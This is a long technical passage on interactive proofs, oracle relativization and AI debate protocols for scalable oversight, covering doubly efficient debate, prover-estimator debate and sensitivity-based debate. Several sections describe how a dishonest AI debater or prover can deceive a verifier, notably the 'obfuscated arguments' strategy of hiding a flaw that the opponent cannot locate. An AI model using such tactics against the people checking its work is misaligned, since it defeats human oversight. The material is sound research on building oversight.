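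The comparison is fair only if queries have polynomial length. A machine with polynomial memory can run for exponential time, and if it could use that time to write exponentially long queries, it would reach parts of the oracle that the verifier cannot. Aaronson and Wigderson point out in *Algebrization* that IP = PSPACE would then trivially fail to relativize.

### Where Shamir's protocol gets stuck

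The false formula ∃x ∀y (y ≠ x) illustrates the problem. Suppose the verifier can no longer read the condition y ≠ x and can only query an oracle that returns 1 for the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The protocol works as before until the verifier has drawn the random numbers 5 and 10. The verifier then has to find the condition's value at x = 5, y = 10, but the oracle accepts only bits. If x represented whether a contract includes a certain clause, a lawyer could judge the contract with the clause (x = 1) or without it (x = 0), but x = 5 would not describe any contract the lawyer could judge.

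The verifier can't leave this step out. The cheating prover in the earlier example sent the polynomials x and 5 − 4y. An honest prover would send the same messages for the true formula ∃x ∀y (x OR y). Its condition, x OR y, differs from the example's condition, y ≠ x, only at (1, 1), where OR gives 1 and y ≠ x gives 0. So until the last step, the verifier can't distinguish a liar from an honest prover with a slightly different oracle. The verifier catches the lie in the last step because the polynomials for the two conditions differ at nearly every point of the field. At (5, 10), the polynomial for OR gives 66 and the one for y ≠ x gives 99.

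The verifier could work out a suitable value from the oracle's answers on bits, but it would need all of them. The only polynomial that agrees with the oracle on bits and has degree at most 1 in each variable is x + y − 2xy. At (5, 10), its value is a weighted sum of the four answers:

36 · A(0, 0) − 40 · A(0, 1) − 45 · A(1, 0) + 50 · A(1, 1) = −85, or 16 modulo 101.

This differs from 99 because several polynomials can agree on bits and disagree elsewhere. This is harmless as long as the prover and verifier use the same polynomial. The difficulty is the number of queries, which is 4 for two variables but 2^100 for a hundred. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for the failure of sum-check: the verifier cannot efficiently extend the oracle's function to the finite field.

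### Why debate still works

In a debate about the same formula, Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, and the verifier queries the oracle on (x, y). If Alice picks x = 1, Bob picks y = 1, the oracle answers 0, and Bob wins. If the oracle computed OR instead, it would answer 1 and Alice would win. Bob finds the one query on which the two oracles differ, so the verifier doesn't have to search for it or spread the difference over a field.

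The general proof needs almost no change. Fortnow notes that every problem in PSPACE^A translates into a quantified formula whose condition may contain terms such as A(x₃, x₇, x₈), and that the translation makes no oracle queries. Alice and Bob choose the bits as before. The condition is a list of clauses that must all hold, each with at most one oracle term. Bob can therefore point to a clause he says fails, and the verifier settles the debate with one query. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can still search the tree of possible debates, querying the oracle whenever the verifier would. Debate therefore decides exactly the problems in PSPACE^A, for every oracle A.

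### The oracle separations

A different proof of Shamir's theorem might conceivably have avoided the trouble with the last step. Two theorems rule this out.

The first concerns coNP, the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a short written proof. One such problem is deciding whether no group of 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another. In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, Sipser and Fortnow (1988) constructed an oracle A under which some problem in coNP^A has no interactive proof. They conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. A year later, Fortnow, Lund, Karloff and Nisan refuted the conjecture with the polynomial method they had developed.

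Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, showed that this failure is typical of oracles, not limited to specially built ones. If a fair coin flip sets oracle A's answer to each query, then with probability 1 some problem in PSPACE^A has no interactive proof, and the same is true of coNP^A.

The proof of the statement about PSPACE uses the question of whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the strings of length n. A machine can go through the strings one at a time and store only whether the count so far is odd or even. Two debaters can settle the question by repeatedly halving the set of strings, as they did with the primes, which leaves the verifier a single string to query. The case of n = 100, with a verifier that makes at most a million queries, shows why a lone prover fails.

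1. Suppose the number of "yes" answers is odd and the prover convinces the verifier of this with probability above 2/3.
2. Since there are 2^100 strings, there must be at least one that the verifier queries with probability below 10^−24.
3. Change the oracle's answer for that string. The number of "yes" answers is now even, so the claim is false.
4. Let the prover carry on as if nothing had changed. The verifier can notice the change only by querying that string, so it still accepts with probability above 2/3 − 10^−24, when soundness allows at most 1/3.

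The verifier is therefore wrong about at least one of the two oracles. Chang and colleagues group oracles into pairs that differ in one rarely queried string, and show that any given verifier fails on nearly half of all oracles once n is large. With a random oracle, the verifier has a new chance to fail at infinitely many lengths, so its probability of always being right is zero. There are only as many possible verifiers as whole numbers, so the probability that any of them succeeds is also zero.

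The statement about coNP needs a different question, one for which a "no" answer has a short proof. Chang and colleagues divide the strings into blocks (for n = 100, 2^50 blocks of 50 strings) and ask whether every block contains at least one "no". A block with 50 "yes" answers proves that the answer to this question is "no". A random oracle has no such block about 37 percent of the time, and in those cases changing one rarely queried block to all "yes" fools the verifier as before.

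Chang and colleagues also found that an oracle can destroy the large gap that an interactive proof needs between the prover's chances of success for true and false claims. They describe a protocol that halves a long computation as a debate does, except that the verifier tosses a coin to decide which half to check. Unlike Shamir's protocol, this works with any oracle, since the verifier can check the one remaining step with an ordinary query. But as in games against nature, the prover's chance of success may be only very slightly lower for a false claim than for a true one. If the definition of an interactive proof allowed such tiny differences, a single prover would reach PSPACE^A under every oracle.

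Oracles can block interactive proofs for much easier problems. Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, constructed an oracle under which some problems that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time have no interactive proof with an ordinary verifier. Their problem is to decide whether one yes-or-no function is correlated with the Fourier transform of another. Oral and Podder (2026), in *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, gave a version that a quantum computer solves with certainty in three queries.

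A second prover helps here even if it is not an opponent. Aaronson and colleagues showed that, relative to any oracle, two provers who cannot communicate with each other can convince an ordinary verifier of the result of any polynomial-time quantum computation. But such provers cannot replace debaters in general. Fortnow's thesis, *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), constructs an oracle relative to which they cannot prove everything in coNP, even with several of them.

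### The case for requiring relativization

These theorems are the basis of a strong claim about AI safety. According to Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, holds that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to the field. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an AI system's output is good often depends on human judgement.
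2. People can answer questions, but nobody can express their judgement as a formula, so a protocol has to treat it as a black box.
3. Nobody knows exactly which function the black box computes, so a guarantee should hold for any oracle, or at least for a typical one.
4. With a typical oracle, a single prover cannot reach PSPACE, while two competing provers can do so with every oracle.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) adds that we don't know what capabilities future AI systems will have, which is another reason to want guarantees that hold for any oracle.

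The requirement is a rule of thumb. If a program can check the answers, the first two premises don't apply, and non-relativizing methods may be stronger. For example, Chen and colleagues mention "self-proving models", which Amit and colleagues train to give an interactive proof with each answer. These models are meant for computations that already have interactive proofs.

A protocol can relativize and still be unsafe. Giving everyone the same oracle takes account of the limits of human judgement, but it also assumes that debaters can predict every answer the judge would give. A real debater may not know which clause a lawyer would reject, and so may lose a debate it could have won.

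### Human judgement is not an arbitrary function

The premise that a guarantee should hold for any oracle is the easiest to dispute. Fortnow warned against drawing conclusions about ordinary computation from random oracles. The proofs first fix a random oracle, which contains a huge amount of information, and then choose a problem that exploits this information. One such problem is to decide whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, where changing one answer out of 2^100 reverses the result. People don't ask this kind of question about human judgment, such as whether a panel of lawyers approves of an odd number of clauses.

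Chen and colleagues argue that human judgement is error-prone, so a result that changes with a few of the answers doesn't mean much. They built single-prover protocols for computations whose results survive such changes. This is a good reply for questions such as whether most readers would find a text clear. The contract is a harder case, because a single bad clause among a thousand can make it unacceptable. Chen and colleagues are right that the lawyers' overall verdict is unreliable if they are likely to misjudge at least one clause. But the company still needs to know about the bad clause, and in a debate Bob can point to it.

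### Replacing the judge with a program

The premise that judgement is a black box fails if a neural network takes the place of the human judge. A network is a program, and anyone who has its weights can describe it as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Arithmetization then works as usual. If gate g computes the AND of gates i and j, for example, Aaronson and Wigderson use one variable for the output of each gate and include the factor

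x_g · x_i · x_j + (1 − x_g)(1 − x_i · x_j),

which is 1 if x_g is the correct output and 0 if it is not. Multiplying the factors for all gates gives a polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any point.

This is possible in principle but would take a lot of computation. Even a small network has millions of gates. With a million variables, the version of Shamir's protocol that Katz describes would take about 500 billion rounds.

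The proof would also be about the network's verdict, not a person's. If the network approves some clauses that every lawyer would reject, a dishonest prover can choose one and give a valid proof that the network approves it. The same danger exists when a network judges a debate, because Bob may point out the flaw in the clause but still has to get the network to accept his objection.

### Extending the oracle

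Aaronson and Wigderson studied verifiers that may ask the oracle about field elements as well as bits. A *low-degree extension* of an oracle A is a polynomial Ã that agrees with A on bits and whose degree in each variable stays below a fixed limit. They proved that, for every oracle A and every such extension Ã, a verifier that may query Ã can check any problem in PSPACE^A with a single prover. This works because the verifier uses its description of the condition only in the last step, where it can query Ã for any oracle terms in that description.

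In the example, x + y − 2xy is a low-degree extension of the oracle. The verifier asks for its value at (5, 10), receives 16, and rejects the cheating prover's claim of 66.

Aaronson and Wigderson say that a theorem of this kind *algebrizes*. Their definition gives only the verifier's side access to the extension Ã. The problem may depend on A but not on the values of Ã at non-Boolean inputs, and they did not know how to prove the theorem without this restriction. Fortnow had earlier avoided this asymmetry with special oracles that contain their own extensions, the extensions of those, and so on. IP and PSPACE are equal again relative to these oracles.

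A low-degree extension is realistic for a database. Chen and colleagues note that any database of bits has one, and that a trusted operator can compute its value at a given point by reading every record once. This is feasible even with a million records. To do the same for human judgement, the operator would first have to collect a person's answers to every possible question.

Nobody could answer such queries by intuition either. Aaronson and Wigderson credit Juma and colleagues with an observation that shows why. If an extension has degree at most 1 in each variable, its value at the point where every variable is 1/2, multiplied by 2^n, is the sum of the oracle's answers to all n-bit queries. In the field of 101 elements, 1/2 is 51, because 2 · 51 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101. The extension x + y − 2xy has the value 51 at (51, 51), and 4 · 51 = 204, which is 2 modulo 101. This matches the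 oracle, which answers "yes" twice. With n = 100 and a large enough field, one such answer would be enough to compute how many of 2^100 questions a person would answer with "yes", and therefore whether that number is odd, without a prover.

### What the verifier must know

In Shamir's protocol, the verifier needs a complete formal description of the question, or an oracle that can stand in for the missing parts at points outside the bits. It doesn't need any judgement of its own. In a debate, the verifier can do without the description, but it must be able to answer the small question that the debaters leave it with. For four kinds of question, the last step looks like this:

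| Question about | Last step in Shamir's protocol | Last step in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Go on a large board | Evaluate a polynomial made from the rules | Score one finished game |
| A database | Obtain one value of its low-degree extension | Look up one record |
| A neural network's verdicts | Evaluate a polynomial made from the whole network | Run the network on one input |
| A lawyer's view of a contract | Obtain a value that no lawyer can supply | Ask the lawyer about one clause |

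The debaters choose which small question the human judge answers, so they can pick one the judge would get wrong. Suppose a lawyer would judge 999 of a contract's 1,000 clauses correctly and wrongly reject the remaining one. A random check would probably miss this mistake, but in a debate about whether every clause is acceptable, Bob can win by picking that clause. The theorem defines the right answer by the oracle's answers, which here are the lawyer's judgements, so Bob's win doesn't count as an error. It guarantees that the verdict agrees with those judgements, including any that are wrong.

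## How much work the honest side and the verifier must do

Both PSPACE theorems let the honest side compute for exponential time. In Shamir's protocol for a formula with 100 variables, the honest prover has to combine the results for about 2^100 settings of the variables, which would take about 40,000 years at 10^18 settings per second. In the debate about the same formula, Alice has to know which value of her first bit leaves a true formula, and every known general method for finding this out takes exponential time. A guarantee that depends on this much computation does not apply to any real AI system.

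*Doubly efficient* protocols limit the honest side's work too. In *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldreich uses the term for interactive proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in almost linear time, little more than the time needed to read the question. A dishonest prover may still have unlimited computing power. These protocols work only for questions that a polynomial-time machine could answer alone, but the verifier does far less work than it would without a prover.

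### One prover with limited time

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives the example of volunteers who search for large primes on their home computers. A volunteer may skip the search and still report that a range contains no such prime, and the organisers want to check the report without repeating the search.

Shamir's protocol doesn't help here, because its honest prover is slow even when the computation is easy. Suppose a machine with 1,000 bits of memory runs for 2^20 steps, or about a million. The formula that describes this run by its midpoints needs variables for twenty machine states of 1,000 bits each, or 20,000 bits in total. The prover would have to sum over at least 2^20,000 settings of those bits, although it could run the machine quickly.

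Goldwasser and colleagues work directly with the circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that carries out the computation. The gates form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one below. The prover starts with a claim about the output. The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about a single random point in the polynomial encoding of the next layer down. Repeating this for every layer leaves a claim about the input, which the verifier can check by itself. Each sum runs over combinations of gates rather than over all settings of the variables, so the prover's time is polynomial in the number of gates.

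The verifier must go through the circuit layer by layer, so its running time grows with the circuit's depth. For an n-bit input, the running time is n times a polynomial in the depth and the logarithm of the circuit's size. The protocol works well for adding a million numbers, because one can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish after twenty rounds. It is useless for a million steps that each depend on the previous one, because going through a million layers takes longer than doing the computation. The verifier also needs a short description of the circuit, because reading the whole circuit would take too long.

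In *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (2020), Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum removed the dependence on depth for computations that need little memory. They build protocols for long computations from protocols for shorter ones. Suppose a protocol can check any computation of T steps. To prove a computation of 100T steps, the prover sends the machine's state at 99 points along the way, which leaves 100 computations of T steps each. Reingold and colleagues found a way to check all 100 together with much less work than checking each one separately. Checking only a few at random would probably miss a lie that affects just one of them.

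For a computation that takes polynomial time and uses S bits of memory, their verifier runs in time roughly n + poly(S) · n^δ, for any fixed δ > 0. Their proof uses a constant number of messages and is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the verifier's time as S² times a power of log T.

### Two debaters with limited time

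In a debate, Bob can say which of the hundred pieces is wrong, so this machinery isn't needed. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves two theorems about debates without randomness, and its protocol for random processes builds on the same idea.

In the debates by halving that the first theorem covers, Alice can find the midpoints by running the computation once, in about T steps, and looking up the states she needs. Bob also needs about T steps in total to find the wrong half each time. Keeping track of positions in the machine's memory adds a factor of log T, so each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The verifier needs time proportional to S log T, because it reads about log T states of S bits each and carries out one step. If that step is a question to a human, the verifier asks it once.

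The other theorem adds *cross-examination*, in which the debaters and the verifier can question copies of a debater that cannot see each other's answers. The verifier may also read selected parts of the debate. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the verifier reads only the bits on which that step depends. If l is the length of a question to the oracle, this check takes time proportional to l log T, however much memory the computation uses.

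Separate copies make it harder to lie because Alice can't adapt her answers as the debate proceeds. A copy asked only for the result of step 5,000 has no information about which step Bob has attacked or what the other copies have said, so its answers to all possible questions are in effect fixed in advance. With language models, one can run several copies or delete the earlier messages before asking. Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020 and showed that, with computationally unlimited debaters, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the counterpart of NP for proofs of exponential length.

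| Protocol | Honest side's time | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover, Goldwasser and colleagues | polynomial in circuit size | n × polynomial in depth and log of circuit size | not allowed |
| One prover, Reingold and colleagues | polynomial in n | about n + polynomial in S × n^δ | not allowed |
| Debate by halving | T log T | S log T | constant number |
| Debate with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant number |

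Suppose an AI system checks a contract of 10,000 clauses and needs a lawyer's opinion on each. A question about one clause is 8,000 bits (about 1,000 characters). The whole check takes 2^27 steps, about 134 million, and uses a million bits of memory. Leaving out constant factors, each honest debater needs about 3.6 billion steps. The verifier needs about 27 million steps with halving and 216,000 with cross-examination. In both cases the lawyer reads one clause, which takes three minutes, instead of all 10,000, which would take 500 hours at the same pace.

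The one-prover protocols in the table cannot use the lawyer's opinions. Even for a purely mathematical computation of this size, a verifier that needed S² steps, where S is the memory in bits, would take 10^12 steps, far more than the 134 million needed to do the computation itself. The verifier saves work only if S is less than the square root of the number of steps in the computation, which here is about 11,600.

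The debate theorems also cover tasks in which Alice must produce something herself, such as a plan and an argument that it will work. The debate is then about whether the argument passes a step-by-step check. The argument must be one that people could in principle check in full, even if it would take them years.

### How few bits the verifier can read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the verifier's work by the number of bits it reads from the question and the debate together. They call the smallest number that suffices the *debate query complexity* of a problem. Their main theorem is that this number grows no faster than a constant times log n exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems a machine can solve in polynomial space if it also gets a polynomial-length advice string that is the same for all inputs of a given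 length.

In one half of the proof, Alice writes out the verifier's calculation and Bob points to a mistake in it. If the calculation takes a circuit of m gates, the verifier reads log₂ m bits to find the disputed gate and three more for the gate's value and its two inputs.

The other half shows that for problems outside PSPACE/poly, the verifier must read more than O(log n) bits. If a verifier reads at most a · log₂ n bits, for some constant a, there are fewer than n^a positions it could ever look at, counting every combination of bits it might read. The debaters can skip the rounds it never looks at, so the debate has polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list where the verifier looks next and how it decides in each case. A machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins if it gets this table as its advice string.

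For a million-bit input, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of bits the verifier reads at around 20, the base-2 logarithm of a million. The exact number depends on the size of the verifier's calculation. If it takes 10^12 gates, the proven bound is 43 bits.

Shallow circuits allow a different debate, in which the players work back from the circuit's output to its input. Suppose the last gate is an AND and Alice says it outputs 0. At least one of the gate's inputs must then be 0, so she names one. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob tries to show that the OR gate outputs 1 by naming one of its inputs that is 1. In a circuit with twenty layers, they reach a single bit of the circuit's input after twenty moves. The verifier reads 21 bits, consisting of the moves and that input bit, and takes the input bit's value as the answer.

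Proving that some easily computed problem requires much more reading would be hard. A proof that it requires reading at least log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates, and the strongest lower bound of this kind that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

These results measure only how much the verifier reads, and they still assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice may have to write down a trillion values, and Bob has to find the wrong one.

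### When the provers are too weak

An interactive proof loses completeness if the prover can't do the work that the theorem requires of an honest one. The prover may know that a claim is true but be unable to compute the polynomials that would prove it, so the verifier rejects the claim. The verifier still rejects false claims, because soundness holds against every prover.

A debate can lose soundness because the verifier relies on Bob to refute false claims. If Bob can't find the flaw, the verifier accepts the claim. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes, perhaps unrealistically, two AI systems with the same abilities, one of them truthful. Even equal abilities are not enough, because constructing a flawed argument can be much easier than finding the flaw.

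Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example from Barnes about prime numbers.

Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For instance, if x is an odd prime, 2^(x−1) leaves the remainder 1 when divided by x. For x = 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 89 and 97. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of the same idea, takes a computer only moments even for a number with 600 digits.

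Suppose x is the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each, and Alice claims that x is prime. She argues that no number from 2 up to the square root of x divides it, then splits this range in two and says that neither half contains a divisor. Bob knows from a primality test that she is wrong, but he can't tell which half contains the divisor without factoring x. Nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. Bob can only guess, and he would have to guess right about 1,000 times in a row to narrow the range to a divisor. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, since she says the same thing about every range.

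A single prover that had to show by sum-check that x has no divisors in the range would almost certainly fail if the claim were false, whatever its abilities. However, a prover with limited time couldn't use sum-check for a number that really is prime, because it would have to sum over some 10^300 candidates.

Doubly efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. She can't list all 10^300 candidates, and Bob can check any argument short enough for her to write down. But the debaters can then no longer go straight to the disputed point, which was much of the appeal of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this requirement to making a programmer document every piece of a program so thoroughly that the documentation already answers every possible criticism. They add that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's empirical work, so debaters may well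 discover them in training.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-estimator debate* no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
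2. Alice breaks the claim into q subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for all combinations of answers to the subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim.
4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The size of the gain or loss is the size of the difference.
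5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process with it. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose Alice claims that x is prime, divides the range of possible divisors into ten parts, and says that none contains a divisor of x. Bob knows that exactly one part does, but not which. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true, and the claim that x is prime no chance. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she gains nothing. She could gain on average only if she knew more than Bob about where the divisor is.

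The soundness theorem extends this to every strategy Alice might use. For each one, there is a Bob whose probabilities Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all combinations equally likely. Whenever Alice has a way to tell his probabilities from the truth, the proof uses it to adjust them. She runs out of such ways after a limited number of adjustments, so the final Bob is not much more complicated than Alice. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

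Bob's extra work grows in proportion to 2^(3q), among other factors, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice must split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

Bob's new role makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose x is prime, and Alice divides the range into 1,000 parts, none of which contains a divisor. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and give each a 99.9 percent chance of being true. He is wrong about x, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice earns almost nothing for being right. An honest Bob who faced a false claim with a hidden flaw would give the same probabilities, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases, and Alice fails in both.

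To win with a true claim, Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 subclaims to be true has ρ = 1,000. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the majority decides, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable findings (a sixth of all studies) would have to be reversed to overturn the majority.

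Alice needs only one stable argument, even if she knows many unstable ones. To argue that x is prime, she could use the Miller–Rabin test with 100 randomly chosen starting numbers. A prime passes for every starting number, while an odd number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter of all possible starting numbers. If x counts as prime when it passes more than half of the 100 tests, at least 50 results would have to be wrong to overturn a true claim, so ρ is 2.

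If the argument is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. The protocol ensures this by raising the stakes by a factor of ρ at each level, so that catching Bob in a lie late in the debate makes up for earlier losses. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 on a scale where the final stake is 1. This signal is so weak that researchers would need many debates to detect it in training.

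Without stability, the protocol may reject true claims, just as an interactive proof with a weak prover may, but an honest Bob can still counter false ones. This protection is weaker than ordinary soundness because it holds only on average over many questions and the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's. The first version of the paper, from 2025, contained an error in the definition of stability that invalidated its main theorem. Three authors who joined later found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

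### A debate based on sensitivity

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen also published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but she must also state an answer to each. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too much on a few of these answers, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with it until a human can judge what is left.

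Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is sound because 66 of 99 published papers support it, and a majority decides. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't really support it, since otherwise there would still be a majority of 50. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has a chance of at least 17/66, or about 26 percent, of finding a false subclaim. He doesn't need to know anything about the papers. If Alice had counted only 50 supporting papers, one mistake would overturn her conclusion. Bob would then have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

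For other kinds of argument, Bob measures the sensitivity by giving each subclaim a weight, so that every set of mistakes that could overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. The smallest possible sum of the weights is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, which is the same as ρ in prover-estimator debate. With 66 papers in favour, Bob gives each a weight of 1/17, for a sum of about 3.9. He then picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her mistakes weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

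In one debate with d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates bring the chance of missing the false claim below one percent. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 subclaims at the lowest level. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate, so the verifier can reject her claim after a single loss.

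This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, because they hold for every individual question and Bob's strategy works against any Alice. Stability is again needed only for completeness, because Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive.

Many important arguments are too sensitive for prover-estimator debate. If a contract is acceptable only when all of its 1,000 clauses are, ρ is 1,000, and Bob would need thousands of debates to be fairly sure of finding one bad clause. Halving the contract repeatedly lowers ρ to 2 at each level, but it takes ten levels, and the factors multiply to 2^10, or 1,024. Mathematical proofs have the same problem, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that depend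 on less exact evidence.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels and every subclaim at the lowest level requires a separate judgement. Then, for any checker that uses m judgements, one can change some of the judge's answers so that the conclusion becomes false and the checker detects this with probability at most m/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a checker that is right at least 90 percent of the time needs at least 52 judgements.

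The bound counts Bob's judgements together with the verifier's. Doubly efficient debate is consistent with the bound because, although the verifier asks the human only once, an honest Bob goes through the whole argument himself. To get below the bound, a protocol would have to use some structure in human judgement or what the debaters already know. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do for human judgement what Shamir's protocol does for a formula, since that would amount to reading the code that implements human judgement.

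## One-prover protocols that allow black-box judgments

A single prover can convince a verifier about a computation that depends on human judgement if changing a few of the judgements would not change the result. No protocol can help without some such condition, as a simple counting question shows.

### When every answer matters

For example, a computation might ask a panel of judges 10,000 yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. The prover claims the number is odd. The verifier may ask the panel 100 of the questions, and an honest prover always convinces the verifier when the claim is true.

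A second panel might agree with the first on every question except one, picked at random. Its number of "yes" answers would then be even, so the claim would be false. As in the proof by Chang and colleagues, a dishonest prover can reverse the answer that differs and otherwise act as the honest prover did with the first panel. The verifier asks that question with probability at most 1 percent, so it accepts the false claim at least 99 percent of the time. To reduce the error probability to one third, the verifier would have to ask at least 6,667 of the 10,000 questions.

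Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, used this kind of argument to prove a general theorem about the random oracle model (ROM), in which coin tosses set the oracle's answers. They showed that some computations of t steps have no protocol in which the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle grows more slowly than t. The proof by Chang and colleagues used a count over exponentially many strings, which no real prover could carry out, whereas the newer theorem covers computations that a prover can easily run. It also rules out protocols that only have to withstand provers with limited computing power, because the dishonest prover does the same work as the honest one, apart from reversing one answer.

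A second theorem concerns questions such as "is there a text of t bits about which the judges would answer 'yes' to each of t questions?" The prover can settle this by sending the text. Barbara and colleagues showed that in any protocol, the prover's messages must grow in proportion to t. This holds even if the verifier may ask far more than t questions, because without the text it doesn't know what to ask about.

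Two debaters could settle the question about the 10,000 answers with a single judgement by halving the list 14 times. A single prover can achieve a similar reduction in judgements only if the computation or the oracle has helpful structure. In slides on their result, Barbara and colleagues mention the easiest case, an oracle whose answers are simple to learn. The two parties can learn such an oracle and then use an ordinary interactive proof. The protocols of Chen and colleagues cover two harder cases, computations that tolerate some wrong answers and oracles that are low-degree polynomials.

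### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, suppose a publisher asks 1,000 readers whether a text is clear and goes by the majority. If 700 say "yes", 199 of them could change their minds and 501 would still say "yes", so the computation is 0.199-robust. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every possible input. Guan and colleagues, in a later paper, require it only on the input in question, so a majority vote qualifies whenever the vote isn't close.

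The definition needs more care if later questions depend on earlier answers, because changing one answer may then change which questions follow. The judge's real answers to these new questions count as correct, and only answers that contradict the judge count towards ε.

The protocols for robust computations share a simple plan:

1. The prover runs the computation and makes a list of every question to the judge, with the answer it claims the judge would give.
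2. It proves that the computation, when it receives these answers, asks these questions and produces the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks a few entries at random and puts those questions to the judge. It rejects if any answer differs from the one on the list.

The second step involves no black box because the answers are now just data, so the usual algebraic methods work. If the claimed result is false, robustness ensures that any list leading to it contains more than a fraction ε of wrong answers. The third step is to look for one of these.

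If a tenth of the answers are wrong, a random check misses them with probability 0.9. Eleven checks all miss with probability 0.9^11, or about 0.31, and 44 checks all miss less than one percent of the time, whether the list has a thousand answers or a billion. But in the question about odd and even, a liar has to change only one answer in 10,000, and 44 checks would almost certainly miss it.

The list may be too long for the verifier to read, so the prover keeps it and reveals single entries on request. A dishonest prover could then use a false list in the second step but give true answers to the spot checks. Each protocol therefore needs a way to make the prover use the same list for both.

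### Four protocols and their costs

The simplest of the four protocols by Chen and colleagues is for computations in which no question depends on an earlier answer. The input and the judge then determine the correct list. The two parties use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list but can still tell if the list is far from every acceptable one. The prover supplies those entries and uses the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to prove that the computation asks the questions they contain. The verifier puts the same questions to the judge. Any entry that passes both tests matches the correct list. If the claimed result is false, the correct list is far from every list that would lead to that result, so the proof almost certainly fails.

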